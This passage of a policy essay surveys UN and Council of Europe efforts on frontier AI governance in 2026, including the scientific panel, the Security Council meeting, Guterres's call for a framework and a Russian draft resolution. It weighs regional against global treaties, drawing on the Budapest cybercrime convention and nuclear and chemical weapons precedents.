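The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Ukraine abstained because one member is Russian; two others are Chinese, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). In a preliminary report in July, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities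 (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). It then published a brief on AI agents that described the Hugging Face break-in. The panel gives rival governments a common account of the facts, which they will need if they ever negotiate, but it cannot require a company to hand over evidence.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

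In September, France, as president of the UN Security Council, held the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and said no country could contain frontier risks alone (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also wanted governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to verify each other's claims.

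The permanent members disagreed more than the experts did. France wanted states to write rules together within the UN, and Britain stressed safety and openness by companies. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador thought each state should choose its own controls.

On 23 November, at the Barbados summit, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants them to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight. His proposals include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses; the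 AI Convention hardly covers near misses. His proposals do not include automatic thresholds or the security of model weights. A day later he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to push for the framework.

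The following day, EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that a General Assembly committee had approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in civilian AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States, Norway, Switzerland and Japan voted against it, and the EU and Britain also objected. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The governments that wrote the AI Convention therefore disagree with much of the world even about how the UN should discuss AI.

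| Initiative | Position in early December 2026 | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 40 experts, preliminary report in July | No |
| Global Dialogue | First session held in July | No |
| Security Council | A briefing in September and an open debate in November | Not so far, but its decisions can bind every UN member |
| Guterres's framework | A call for talks | No |
| Russian draft resolution | Through committee on a divided vote | No, Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations |
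| US–China incident channel | Dialogue under way | A political commitment between two governments |
| Paris Call for AI Security | 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders have signed | No |

The Security Council is the only body on this list that could impose a rule on every state without waiting for ratifications. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on frontier AI could require every state to make its developers test their models for weapons abilities. But the United States, China and Russia each have a veto, and after the September meeting it is hard to imagine Washington or Moscow supporting such a text soon.

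### Whether regional rules can come first and spread

Supporters of a regional start can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the UN has nothing binding to offer, that Europe could agree on a text now, and that others may join or copy it later. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) is the best test of this argument because it came from the same organisation and has had 25 years to spread.

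The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped draft the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and signed it on the first day, in November 2001. The United States ratified it in 2006 and was the only Party from outside the Council of Europe until Japan ratified it in 2012. Membership then grew faster, as countries including Australia, Canada, Chile, Argentina, Ghana, the Philippines and Brazil joined. The convention now has about 80 Parties, more than 30 of them from outside the Council of Europe, and other governments have used it as a model for their own laws.

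Some important states have not joined the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Russia stayed out even while it was a member of the Council, because it objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government. China and India also stayed out, India partly because it had no role in the drafting. South Africa signed but never ratified. Brazil raised objections like India's for years but joined in 2022, which suggests that resentment at being left out can fade when membership is useful enough.

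The refusals eventually led to a rival treaty. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to back a Russian proposal to draft a UN convention on cybercrime. The split was almost the same as on Russia's AI draft in 2026. Most Western governments had opposed the plan, but they joined the talks to influence the result. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. More than 60 countries, including Russia and China but not the United States, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

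A regional convention can supply the material for a global treaty, but this can take decades, and the new negotiators can keep its powers while weakening its safeguards. The UN cybercrime treaty took many of its offences and investigative powers from the Budapest Convention, but came 23 years later. Campaign groups and technology companies complained that the UN version had weaker safeguards and would help repressive governments collect evidence against their critics.

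Parts of the comparison apply to frontier AI. The entry rules are similar, non-European states helped with both treaties, and the Council of Europe knows how to train officials in countries that join. If an accident suddenly made governments want rules, they might not have time to write them from scratch, and a detailed protocol would be ready to copy.

The incentives to join a frontier protocol are quite different from those for the Budapest Convention. Police in a country that joined the Budapest Convention could immediately ask for evidence held in other Parties, above all the United States, where the big internet companies are. A country that joins a frontier protocol takes on burdens, while most of the benefit goes to the whole world. For the United States or China, those burdens would include letting outsiders examine companies they regard as strategic. The protocol's Parties could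 make joining more attractive by sharing test results and incident reports only with each other. That would attract countries without developers of their own, such as Ghana or Uruguay. It would do less to attract the United States and China, which can already get this information from their own companies.

The United States, home to the most important companies, also joined the cybercrime convention early. It ratified within five years of the convention's opening for signature and then encouraged other countries to join. It has signed the AI Convention, but there is little prospect that it will ratify it and encourage others to do so.

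A frontier AI treaty also has less time to gain members than a cybercrime treaty. A cybercrime treaty that helps countries catch more offenders each year is a success even if it takes two decades to cover half the world. Frontier models change every few months, so a protocol that the United States joined only in 2038 might come too late to affect the decisions that mattered. Starting regionally is therefore a convincing way to prepare a text and train evaluators, but a much less convincing way to bring in the main powers in time.

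### Regional and global rules compared

| | Regional treaty of the 46 | Global rules that include the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | At most about a tenth of AI computing power, plus sales in the region | Nearly all leading developers |
| Precision | Could start from the EU's existing rules | Only what rivals will accept, so probably a few narrow duties |
| Speed | About five years to a text, then few ratifications | Also about five years for cybercrime, but months after one nuclear accident |
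| Checking | Experienced inspectors with no access abroad | Access where it matters most, if rivals allow it |
| Legitimacy | Shared human rights law, but only 8% of the world's people | A voice for every state, including repressive ones |

Global rules would reach so much further than a regional treaty that the other rows of the comparison matter mainly for deciding what to do until global rules exist. The comparison assumes that the United States and China take part. A UN treaty that neither joined would have many more Parties than a European one but would cover few more of the leading developers.

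Regional rules can be more precise than global ones, because 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states already share detailed duties for frontier models, while UN negotiators would have to find wording that the United States, China and Russia could all accept. Amodei's suggestion of narrow agreements is a sensible response, because a short text can be exact. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, for example, would not require any government to give up something it openly wants. But without model testing to back it up, the ban would not make such weapons any harder to develop.

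Regional treaties have only a limited advantage in speed. The UN took five years to get from a mandate to a finished text on cybercrime, as long as the Council of Europe took on AI. The UN convention will probably take longer to enter into force, because it needs 40 ratifications instead of five.

Governments can also move much faster after a shock. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a state to warn others promptly of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders. It entered into force that October. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it, despite the Cold War. The treaty dealt with one narrow duty whose purpose every government could see, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was there to run it. A duty to report serious AI incidents could be equally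 narrow, so Guterres's one-year deadline is plausible for that part of his framework, but it looks far too optimistic for mandatory testing and independent oversight.

Countries do not have to be friendly neighbours to agree to let inspectors into private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, including the United States and China, and its inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year. Chemical companies accepted this partly because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. However, no government has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another member. The existing visits work because they are routine and because a factory's tanks and pipes are easier to understand than a model's weights.

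A regional treaty's legitimacy depends on whose consent should count. The Council of Europe's members mostly have elected governments, and all of them answer to a human rights court. That is a strength if frontier rules let officials enter companies, read private records and withdraw a product that millions of people use. But a dangerous model could harm anyone, and more than nine-tenths of the world's people live outside the Council's 46 member states. Mottley complained in Barbados that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them.

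A seat at the UN does not fully solve that problem. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. In a global negotiation on frontier models, most governments would also depend on the United States, China and a few companies to learn what the models can do. Even without a treaty, European governments could help by paying for other countries' evaluators and sharing test results with them.
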